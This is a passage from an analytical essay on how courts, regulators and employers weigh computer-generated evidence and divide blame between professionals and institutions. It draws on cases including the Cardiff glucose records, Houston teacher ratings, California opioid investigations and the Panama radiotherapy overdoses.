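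By March, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. Baroness Kidron, who had supported the amendment, welcomed this but called it a "quick fix" and asked for further work on the presumption itself. The Bill became law on 8 May. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item under Part 20, which deals with hearsay, on rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. But the committee's next amendments, made in June, left Part 20 unchanged. In September the ministry was still promising a response "in due course" on its web page.

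### Recorded or generated

The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of plagiarism detection. It would leave out evidence "merely captured or recorded by a device", including photographs, text messages and breathalyser readouts. Without some limit, a new section 69 could require prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone that had received a message.

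The glucose evidence seems to fit both what the ministry would exclude and what it would include. A meter measures blood sugar much as a breathalyser measures alcohol, and the ministry would exclude breathalyser readings. But it would include "automated reporting" based on records entered into devices, and gives hospital handheld devices as an example. In a future case like Cardiff, the prosecution could argue that the database only recorded what the meters had measured, and the defence could argue that it was an automated report.

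In Cardiff, the problem arose between the measurement and the report. Software sorted the recordings into two places, a technician moved some of them, and others disappeared. A device can make an accurate recording that is later missing from the file that reaches the court.

It might work better to classify evidence by what a party wants to prove with it. If prosecutors use a high reading to show that a patient needed insulin, the court needs to know whether the meter is accurate. If they use a missing reading to show that a nurse never took one, the court needs to know whether the records are complete, whatever kind of device produced them. The same distinction applies to the access log in the variation on the allergy case. An entry at ten past three is fairly direct evidence that the doctor opened the letter then. A missing entry is useful as evidence only if the system logs every opening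 and displays every letter it lists.

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a software bug at the courts service for England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost, be overwritten or appear to be missing.

### Cost, delay and other ways to test a computer

Governments of both main parties have defended the presumption mainly on grounds of cost and delay. One minister told the Lords in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and another that a change could affect every type of court proceeding. If the prosecution had to prove that each computer was reliable in each driving case, courts with long backlogs would hear fewer cases, and victims and innocent defendants would wait longer. Most computer evidence is also probably accurate, and defendants often do not dispute it.

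Kidron replied that evidence used in nearly every case should not be exempt from scrutiny. Checking such evidence takes time and money, but failing to check it can too. The Cardiff judge complained about the "hundreds of hours" that experts, investigators and lawyers had spent preparing a trial that collapsed over a file nobody had examined. Asking the hospital a few questions about rejected data at the start would have taken far less time.

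A 2021 proposal by a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Thimbleby, is meant to keep most of the savings. In the first stage, the party relying on a computer would disclose documents that a well-run organisation should already have, such as its list of known bugs, its error logs and its security audits. If these revealed no problem, the court could admit the evidence. If they revealed a problem or did not exist, the party would have to prove that no fault had affected the evidence. This would not slow down an ordinary speeding case much, because the same documents would serve for every camera of the same type. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on honest and complete disclosure, which was missing in the Horizon cases.

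PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, suggests a hierarchy from rule-based systems through partly automated ones to complex AI. The project considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, since police now use software to identify suspects and write crime reports. A hierarchy makes sense for AI, whose errors can be hard to trace, but simple systems can also mislead a court. The software in Cardiff followed simple rules about where to send each file.

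American rule-makers have also concentrated on AI. A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had received more than 70 written comments and was to consider in May whether to revise the rule, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The version published for comment exempted simple scientific instruments, so it raises the same question about the glucose meter as the British proposal. Utah brought in its own rule on machine-generated evidence in March 2026.

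### Teachers who could not check their ratings

When the evidence is a score, the professional has to challenge the calculation as well as the facts that went into it. Houston's public schools rated teachers with EVAAS, a commercial program that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. Put simply, it predicts how a class should do from the pupils' earlier scores and gives the teacher credit or blame for the difference. These teachers, unlike the imaginary ones in the Dutch experiments, could lose their jobs, because the district used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts.

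The union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge considered whether the teachers could check their ratings. The program's owner treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district did not audit the results and acknowledged that teachers could not verify them independently. An error in one teacher's data could also change everyone else's rating, because the program compared teachers with one another.

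Suppose, for example, that three classes improve by 2, 4 and 6 points, an average of 4. Measured against that average, the teachers' ratings are −2, 0 and +2. If a clerk entered the first figure wrongly and it should have been 5, the average rises to 5 and the correct ratings are 0, −1 and +1. The second teacher drops from average to below average, although her own class's data hasn't changed. To check her rating, she would need everyone's data. The district had told teachers that it would not correct individual ratings after the analysis was complete, partly because it would have to pay to rerun the whole calculation and might change other teachers' ratings.

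The judge rejected the argument that the ratings were too unreliable for the district to use at all. American constitutional law lets a government use a fairly crude measure if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, such as better teaching. But he allowed the claim about procedure to go to trial. A public employer dismissing someone with a protected right to their job must give them a fair chance to show that the reasons are mistaken. He drew on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples, so nobody could retest them.

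He did not order the company to reveal its code. In his view, a company may keep its secrets, but a public body may then be unable to use the product for decisions like these. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not verify.

In 2016, a New York court examined the substance of a teacher's rating more closely than the Houston court did. Sheri Lederman, an experienced primary school teacher, had scored 14 out of 20 for her pupils' progress one year and 1 out of 20 the next, although they had done about as well in both years. The judge set the second score aside as arbitrary. He could do so because state law allowed him to ask whether the decision about her was rational, while the Houston judge was asking whether the Constitution permitted the policy.

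The Houston approach is more useful to most professionals, since few judges will want to evaluate a statistical model. But it relies on the constitutional right to a fair procedure, which in the United States binds only public employers. A nurse at a private hospital who loses her job over a productivity score would need to find protection in her contract or another law.

### Choosing which doctors to investigate

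Regulators also use data to decide whom to investigate, which is different from using it to prove a charge. California keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. In what became known as the death certificate project, the state's medical board took death certificates from 2012 and 2013 that mentioned prescription opioids and looked up who had prescribed such drugs to the people who died. Medical reviewers then picked out prescribing that seemed inappropriate. The board opened investigations into more than 400 doctors. Many of them learned they were being investigated years after the deaths.

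The method can find dangerous doctors about whom nobody has complained. A patient who has died of an overdose can't report the doctor, and the family may not know that the prescribing was unusual. But the method will also pick out careful doctors who treat many high-risk patients. Suppose that each patient on long-term opioids has a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal overdose each year, however good the doctor is. Over two years, a pain specialist with 500 such patients has about a 63% chance of at least one death, while a family doctor with 20 has about a 4% chance. For the board, a death is therefore stronger evidence of what kind of patients a doctor sees than of how well the doctor prescribes.

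Doctors also objected that a death certificate may list several drugs without establishing which one was fatal, and that the patient may have taken pills prescribed for somebody else. Standards for prescribing opioids had also tightened after 2013, so reviewers might judge old prescriptions by newer rules. Some doctors said that they or their colleagues had stopped treating patients in chronic pain. A board will not notice those patients if it counts only the bad prescribing it uncovers.

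California's courts have put few limits on this sort of search. In *Lewis v. Superior Court* (2017), a patient had complained about a doctor's advice on dieting. The board's investigator searched the state database for three years of the doctor's prescriptions to all his patients and found other matters to pursue. The California Supreme Court held that the board needed neither a warrant nor a subpoena, and that its interest in protecting the public justified the intrusion on the patients' privacy.

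To discipline a doctor, however, the board needs more than a match between two databases. It must obtain the patient's records, and in practice it needs a medical expert to explain how the care fell short. It must then prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. These requirements make a rough selection method easier to defend, because an innocent doctor should be cleared later.

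An investigation can still harm the doctor, since it can last for years and bring heavy legal fees and worry. The reviewing expert also knows from the start that the patient died and that somebody marked the prescribing as suspicious. An expert who reads "overdose death" at the top of a file could anchor on it, much as emergency doctors apparently did on a nurse's mention of heart failure. The board could test for this by mixing in some files of patients who did not die and withholding the outcomes.

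### Looser rules in disciplinary hearings

After the Cardiff trial collapsed, the hospital resumed disciplinary proceedings against one of the nurses. Thimbleby, who saw the records of the hearing, reports that the hospital still used the same database evidence. It found that a patient "did not have 9 blood sugar recordings checked" because the database did not contain them. It justified this finding partly by noting that the burden of proof is lower than in a criminal trial.

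The records are not public, so Thimbleby is the only source for this, and he had been an expert for the defence. His written evidence to the hearing also quoted a passage from the ruling as the judge's view, when it was a summary of the defence's argument. But the judge did say, when giving reasons, that a jury could not conclude from the searches that the readings had never existed, which was enough to make Thimbleby's point.

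The hospital was right that the standard of proof is lower. British health regulators, like employers, decide on the balance of probabilities, so a panel can properly find against a nurse whom a jury would acquit. But a lower standard does not make the evidence stronger. In the earlier example, a missing reading was more likely than not to have been invented only if the system lost fewer than about 1% of genuine readings. A panel with no idea of the loss rate cannot tell whether the evidence meets the lower standard.

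The rules on admitting evidence are looser too. A panel of the Nursing and Midwifery Council can admit evidence that a civil court would exclude, as long as the evidence is relevant and admitting it is fair. There are good reasons for this. Panels exist to protect patients, their members include people from the profession, and a vulnerable patient may be unable to give evidence in person. Strict rules could allow a dangerous nurse to keep working because of a technicality.

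Fairness still puts some limit on the evidence a panel can admit. In *Thorneycroft v Nursing and Midwifery Council* (2014), the High Court overturned a panel's decision because the panel had admitted statements from absent witnesses without properly considering whether this was fair. The court said that a panel must be especially careful when such a statement is the only or decisive evidence on a charge. The same reasoning could apply to evidence from a database, which a nurse cannot cross-examine, but the case was about human witnesses.

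Employers have even more freedom to rely on computer records. Under British unfair dismissal law, an employment tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed that the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The tribunal does not decide whether the employee did it. An employer that reasonably trusted a faulty drug cabinet's records could therefore dismiss an innocent nurse, and the dismissal would be legally fair. Whether that trust was reasonable depends largely on how much the employer should have asked about the cabinet.

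The professional also has fewer means of finding the fault. Cahill and Pugh had senior barristers, a computer science expert and a judge who gave the experts time to examine new data, and everyone still nearly missed the reject folder. A nurse at an internal hearing may have only a union representative and a printout. Losing a job or a registration can do as much harm as a criminal sentence, yet the evidence behind it may never have been seriously tested.

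A panel can do some of this testing with little effort. In the variation on the allergy case, it could ask the hospital's IT staff to show, with a test file, how a scanned letter reaches the ward's screens and when its date appears in the log. It could also check whether other doctors' records have similar gaps. For the nurses in Bridgend, the ward's use of test strips might have provided a separate check, since each test needs one. If nurses had written down far more tests than the strips could account for, the suspicion would have had support from outside the database.

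## Dividing responsibility between the professional and the institution

Accurate records can establish what a professional did, but a reviewing body still has to decide how much of the blame belongs to that person. The usual argument for blaming the professional has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The professional could have overridden the system.
2. The professional could have known that its output was wrong.
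3. The professional had the time and means to check.
4. Therefore, the professional is responsible for the harm.

The doctor in the allergy case could certainly have chosen another drug. Whether the other premises are true depends on how long the file was and how many patients were waiting. A radiotherapy accident in Panama is a harder test of the argument, because the people using the computer had more control than that doctor, and a court sentenced two of them to prison.

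### The Panama accident

Between August 2000 and March 2001, the National Oncology Institute in Panama City gave 28 cancer patients too much radiation. The fullest account of the cause is *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), by experts the International Atomic Energy Agency sent at the government's request. They expressly left aside questions of responsibility.

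Radiotherapy staff put blocks in the path of the beam to shield healthy tissue. At the institute, physicists entered the outline of each block into a planning program made by the American company Multidata, and the program calculated how long to leave the beam on. The program accepted up to four blocks. One doctor wanted five, so the physicists at first left the smallest out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that the program would accept several blocks traced together as a single shape.

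To do this, a physicist traced around the inner edges of all the blocks and then around the outer edges. If the two loops ran in opposite directions, the calculated treatment time was about right. If they ran in the same direction, it was about twice what it should have been, and the program displayed no warning.

Borrás, a medical physicist who investigated the accident for the Pan American Health Organization, calculates in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006) that the 28 patients received on average 65% more radiation than their doctors had prescribed. By August 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation.

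In November 2004 a Panamanian court convicted two of the institute's physicists and acquitted a third. The offence was involuntary manslaughter, according to the technology magazine Baseline, and the prosecutor argued that the physicists had changed the procedure without authorisation. The court sentenced both to four years in prison and barred them from their profession for seven years, according to Borrás, or at least four, according to Baseline. Both appealed. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital or its cancer doctors.

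### What the physicists could have done

The physicists could have overridden the program by writing a different treatment time on the chart. But people override a system only when they think it is wrong, and the physicists did not think the program was wrong.

In other workplaces, professionals may face serious consequences for overriding a system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, which American doctors consult before prescribing opioids. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being labelled "overprescribers" and possibly losing their licences. A hospital or regulator that penalises doctors for overriding a system has less right to blame them for following it.

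It is harder to decide whether the physicists could have known that the treatment times were wrong. The program's manual did not explain how to trace the blocks, and the IAEA team found that a wrong entry produced the same diagram as a correct one. Auditors had also tested the program in February 2001, while patients were still receiving overdoses. They had not been told about the new way of entering several blocks, and they tested it with a single block and found the dose accurate to within 2.1%.

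But the treatment times were about double the usual ones. For one patient, the program calculated 1.01 minutes of radiation per session instead of 0.50. Borrás also thinks that the printed curves showing how the dose would spread through the body looked wrong for that kind of treatment, and that the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed this. Unlike most users of a program, the physicists also had reason to doubt its results because they had changed how they entered the data, so the program's good record no longer applied to their method.

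A manual calculation would have exposed the error. The physicists probably had time for it, even though the department was overstretched, because they used the new method for only 56 patients in seven months, or about two a week. The department treated more than 70 patients a day on one machine, from six in the morning until nine at night, and Borrás lists the shortage of physicists among the causes of the accident.

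A single test of the new method before it was used on patients would have had perhaps an even chance of finding nothing wrong, because the physicists traced the loops in the harmless direction for half of the 56 patients. If the direction varied at random, manual checks of the first five plans would have had about a 97% chance of including a bad one.

The hospital required neither kind of check, which built weak automation bias into its routine. Two physicists signed each chart to confirm that they had copied the computer's figures correctly, but neither recalculated them. When doctors noticed in November 2000 that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, the physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong, because they still didn't check the computer's calculations.

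The premises are therefore roughly true of the physicists, so it is fair to hold them partly responsible. But similar premises are true of others. The hospital's managers could have required manual calculations. Panama's radiation regulator had been asking the department for its quality assurance manual since 1997, had never authorised it to operate, and began disciplinary action against the institute in October 2000. Multidata had received at least six complaints about calculation errors with certain types of blocks, according to the US Food and Drug Administration, and had not found the cause.

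A court can blame one party without excusing the others. In Costa Rica in 1996, a physicist miscalibrated a radiotherapy machine, which gave 114 patients overdoses. Borrás reports that the country's Supreme Court upheld the physicist's six-year sentence and allowed patients to seek more compensation from the public agency that ran the hospital. The Panamanian patients had less success against Multidata. A Missouri court dismissed their case because it belonged in Panama, and a Panamanian court dismissed it because they had filed in two places at once, though they could still sue there again.

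### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a pattern she saw after several disasters. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. A faulty device made the autopilot disconnect, and the pilots, who then made fatal errors, received most of the blame.

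The idea fits Panama only in part. The prosecution did concentrate on the people nearest the machine, but those people had considerable control, since they chose the new method and could have tested it. The idea fits better where a hospital buys a system that occasionally fails, gives one doctor forty patients and describes that doctor as the safeguard. Avery points out in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that Elish's evidence is also anecdotal. A few famous accidents cannot establish how often operators take the blame unfairly.

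In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. He argued that the policies do harm because they make a poor system look safe enough to buy and let both the agency and the seller blame someone else. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the system.

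This is a good argument against using human oversight to justify buying a bad system, but a weaker one against oversight itself. Clinicians who received false readings of heart tracings rejected about three-quarters of them. A check that catches that share of errors is worth having, but it is a mistake to plan as though it caught all of them.

### Why personal responsibility still matters

If the hospital always took the blame for a missed error, its staff would have less reason to look for errors. The accountability experiments give this worry some support, since students checked more when they had to answer for their accuracy. The professional is also often the only person who could notice the error. For example, no manager could have known that night that one patient's file contained a letter about penicillin.

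Severe punishment, however, can discourage professionals from reporting faults. The physicists in Panama found the fault themselves and reported it to the doctor on duty. A physicist who has read about the prison sentences might hesitate to do the same, and patients would go on receiving overdoses. Professionals who must explain their checks to a colleague or an inspector have a reason to look for faults and little reason to hide them. Prison seems better suited to people who knew of a danger and ignored it.

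### Too hard on machines, or on people?

In *Robophobia*, Woods worries about the opposite injustice. He argues that people and their laws tolerate enormous risks from humans and almost none from machines. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state's governor stopped the company's tests. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in Arizona that year, and the governor announced no special measures in response. Woods also cites studies in which patients preferred a human doctor even after researchers told them the computer was more effective.

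Woods would ask whether a machine does better than the current method, and would not reject it just because it sometimes fails. That is the right question for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system. If the system would halve the number of missed cancers, rejecting it because of one notorious error would harm patients whom nobody would ever identify.

Woods's figures on cars are less convincing. Human drivers in Arizona covered far more miles than Uber's test cars, so the two death counts are not comparable measures of risk. He also quotes Tesla's report of one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one crash for every 492,000 miles across the United States. But drivers use those features mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and a person was still supervising the car.

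Avery tested how people assign responsibility for an accident after a machine has passed control to a person. In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents. In each, the AI in a semi-autonomous car had told the driver to take over before the crash. Participants assigned fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. Other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that made it, and the averages were 12.5 and 15.4. In a further version, the ratings differed little whether participants were asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

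Avery calls this "fumble bias", because the person who receives control gets most of the blame even when the handover made failure likely. The accidents varied in how long the driver had been out of practice, how serious the problem was and how soon the crash followed. But in some of them the driver had been back in control for half an hour or more, and blaming the driver in those cases is hardly a bias. The experiment also didn't test handovers from one person to another, so participants may simply have thought that whoever is driving is responsible.

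A second experiment did include that comparison. It described a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, although $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. The judge had followed a recommendation from an AI system in one version and from a human expert in the other. The 130 participants used a similar scale, where 0 meant the judge was entirely at fault. Their ratings averaged 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. The second average was not significantly different from an even split.

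Participants also rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge. Higher ratings tended to go with more assigned fault. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of doing wrong, and blame the person because they don't see the machine as capable of it. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

It may be possible to correct the bias. In a final experiment with 80 people, those who read that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage gave an average of 49.4, compared with 38.3 for those who did not. But the text stated outright that a handover sets the recipient up to fail, and a judge could hardly say that to a jury deciding whether the recipient had been careless.

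Woods and Avery can both be right, because a society can be too reluctant to use machines and still blame people too readily when a machine is involved. Both arguably happened after the Uber crash. The governor stopped the tests, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. A hospital that made both mistakes would turn down some systems that would help patients, and leave staff to take the blame when the systems it did buy went wrong.

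### Is there a duty to use one's own judgment?

Some philosophers think professionals owe the people they serve more than a check for errors. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when a decision could kill or seriously harm someone, a human takes part so that somebody can answer for it morally. That person must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the case. If they have seen contrary evidence and defer to the system anyway (the strong form of automation bias), the only reason they can give is that the machine is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider a fatal error of this kind more troubling than the same error by a machine officially deciding alone.

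In one example, a system labels a spot on a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that its edges are spiky and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking, both recognised warning signs. The radiologist thinks the spot is probably not benign, but discharges the patient without follow-up because the system seems more authoritative.

One objection is that the patient came for the right treatment. If the system is reliably better than the radiologist, a radiologist who insists on independent judgment puts the patient at greater risk of the wrong treatment. Jovchevski and colleagues make an exception for outputs that people cannot check in a reasonable time, but it does not cover a radiologist who has checked the output and disagrees with it, even though the system could still be more reliable.

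Suppose the hospital has followed up 100 earlier patients who had the same warning signs and whose spots the system also called benign, and the system was right about 90 of them. That record is evidence about this patient, much as the accuracy of a blood test is. A radiologist who relies on it is giving a reason about the patient as well as the machine, so the distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw is less sharp than they suggest.

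Even so, the radiologist should not simply discharge the patient. Giving all 100 patients follow-up scans would probably be worthwhile, because it would find ten cancers, although the other 90 scans would be unnecessary. If the only way to investigate were a dangerous operation, the harm to the other 90 might outweigh the benefit, and following the system could be right. The system is equally accurate in both situations, so somebody still has to consider more than its accuracy when deciding what to do about the disagreement.

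A professional has a duty to exercise judgment but can sometimes fulfil it by deferring to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues would probably not object, since they allow a professional to follow the output after critical reflection. The professional must be able to explain why the system's record applies to the case at hand. The physicists in Panama needed judgment to see that the program's good record came from blocks entered one at a time, though they had no duty to be better at arithmetic than a computer.

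The duty is probably stricter in a courtroom than in a radiology department. A patient mainly wants to know whether a spot on a scan is cancer, but a defendant may reasonably want a human being to listen and give reasons, even if a program could predict reoffending more accurately.

### What institutions can be asked to do

The IAEA team gave hospital managers the duty to set up a system for catching errors and to make sure it works. It recommended that departments formally test, approve and document any change in procedure, and that they review workloads whenever a new technique adds to them. These modest measures would probably have prevented most of the harm in Panama. According to Borrás, the institute later employed five physicists instead of three, and 12 treatment technologists instead of six technicians.

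A hospital can work out whether it has given its staff enough time. If a doctor receives 60 outputs in a shift and a proper check takes four minutes, checking them all takes four hours. If the rota leaves one hour for it, the doctor can check 15, and the hospital has in effect decided that the other 45 will go unchecked. It can hire another doctor, reduce the number of outputs or specify which ones need checking. It should not leave a tired doctor to choose which outputs to check and then discipline that doctor for a bad choice.

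Some checks depend less on anyone's alertness. In radiotherapy, staff can place small detectors on the patient to measure the dose the patient receives, independently of the planning program. The IAEA team recommended this, but acknowledged that some countries would struggle to provide the equipment and training.

Institutions can also plant known errors to test their staff. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. A hospital that ran such tests would also have to count how often staff rejected correct recommendations, or it would reward people who distrust every recommendation.

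Such tests measure a procedure more reliably than they measure a person. A doctor who catches 10 of 20 planted errors has a success rate of 50%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If ten doctors together catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%, which is precise enough for the hospital to conclude that its safeguard misses around half of the errors. Staff who know about the tests may also check more carefully than usual, so the safeguard may miss more errors in ordinary work.

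A test like this would probably have exposed the weakness in Panama at once. If a manager had planted a printout showing twice the correct treatment time, one physicist would have copied the figure onto the chart, and the other would have confirmed that the chart matched the printout and signed it.
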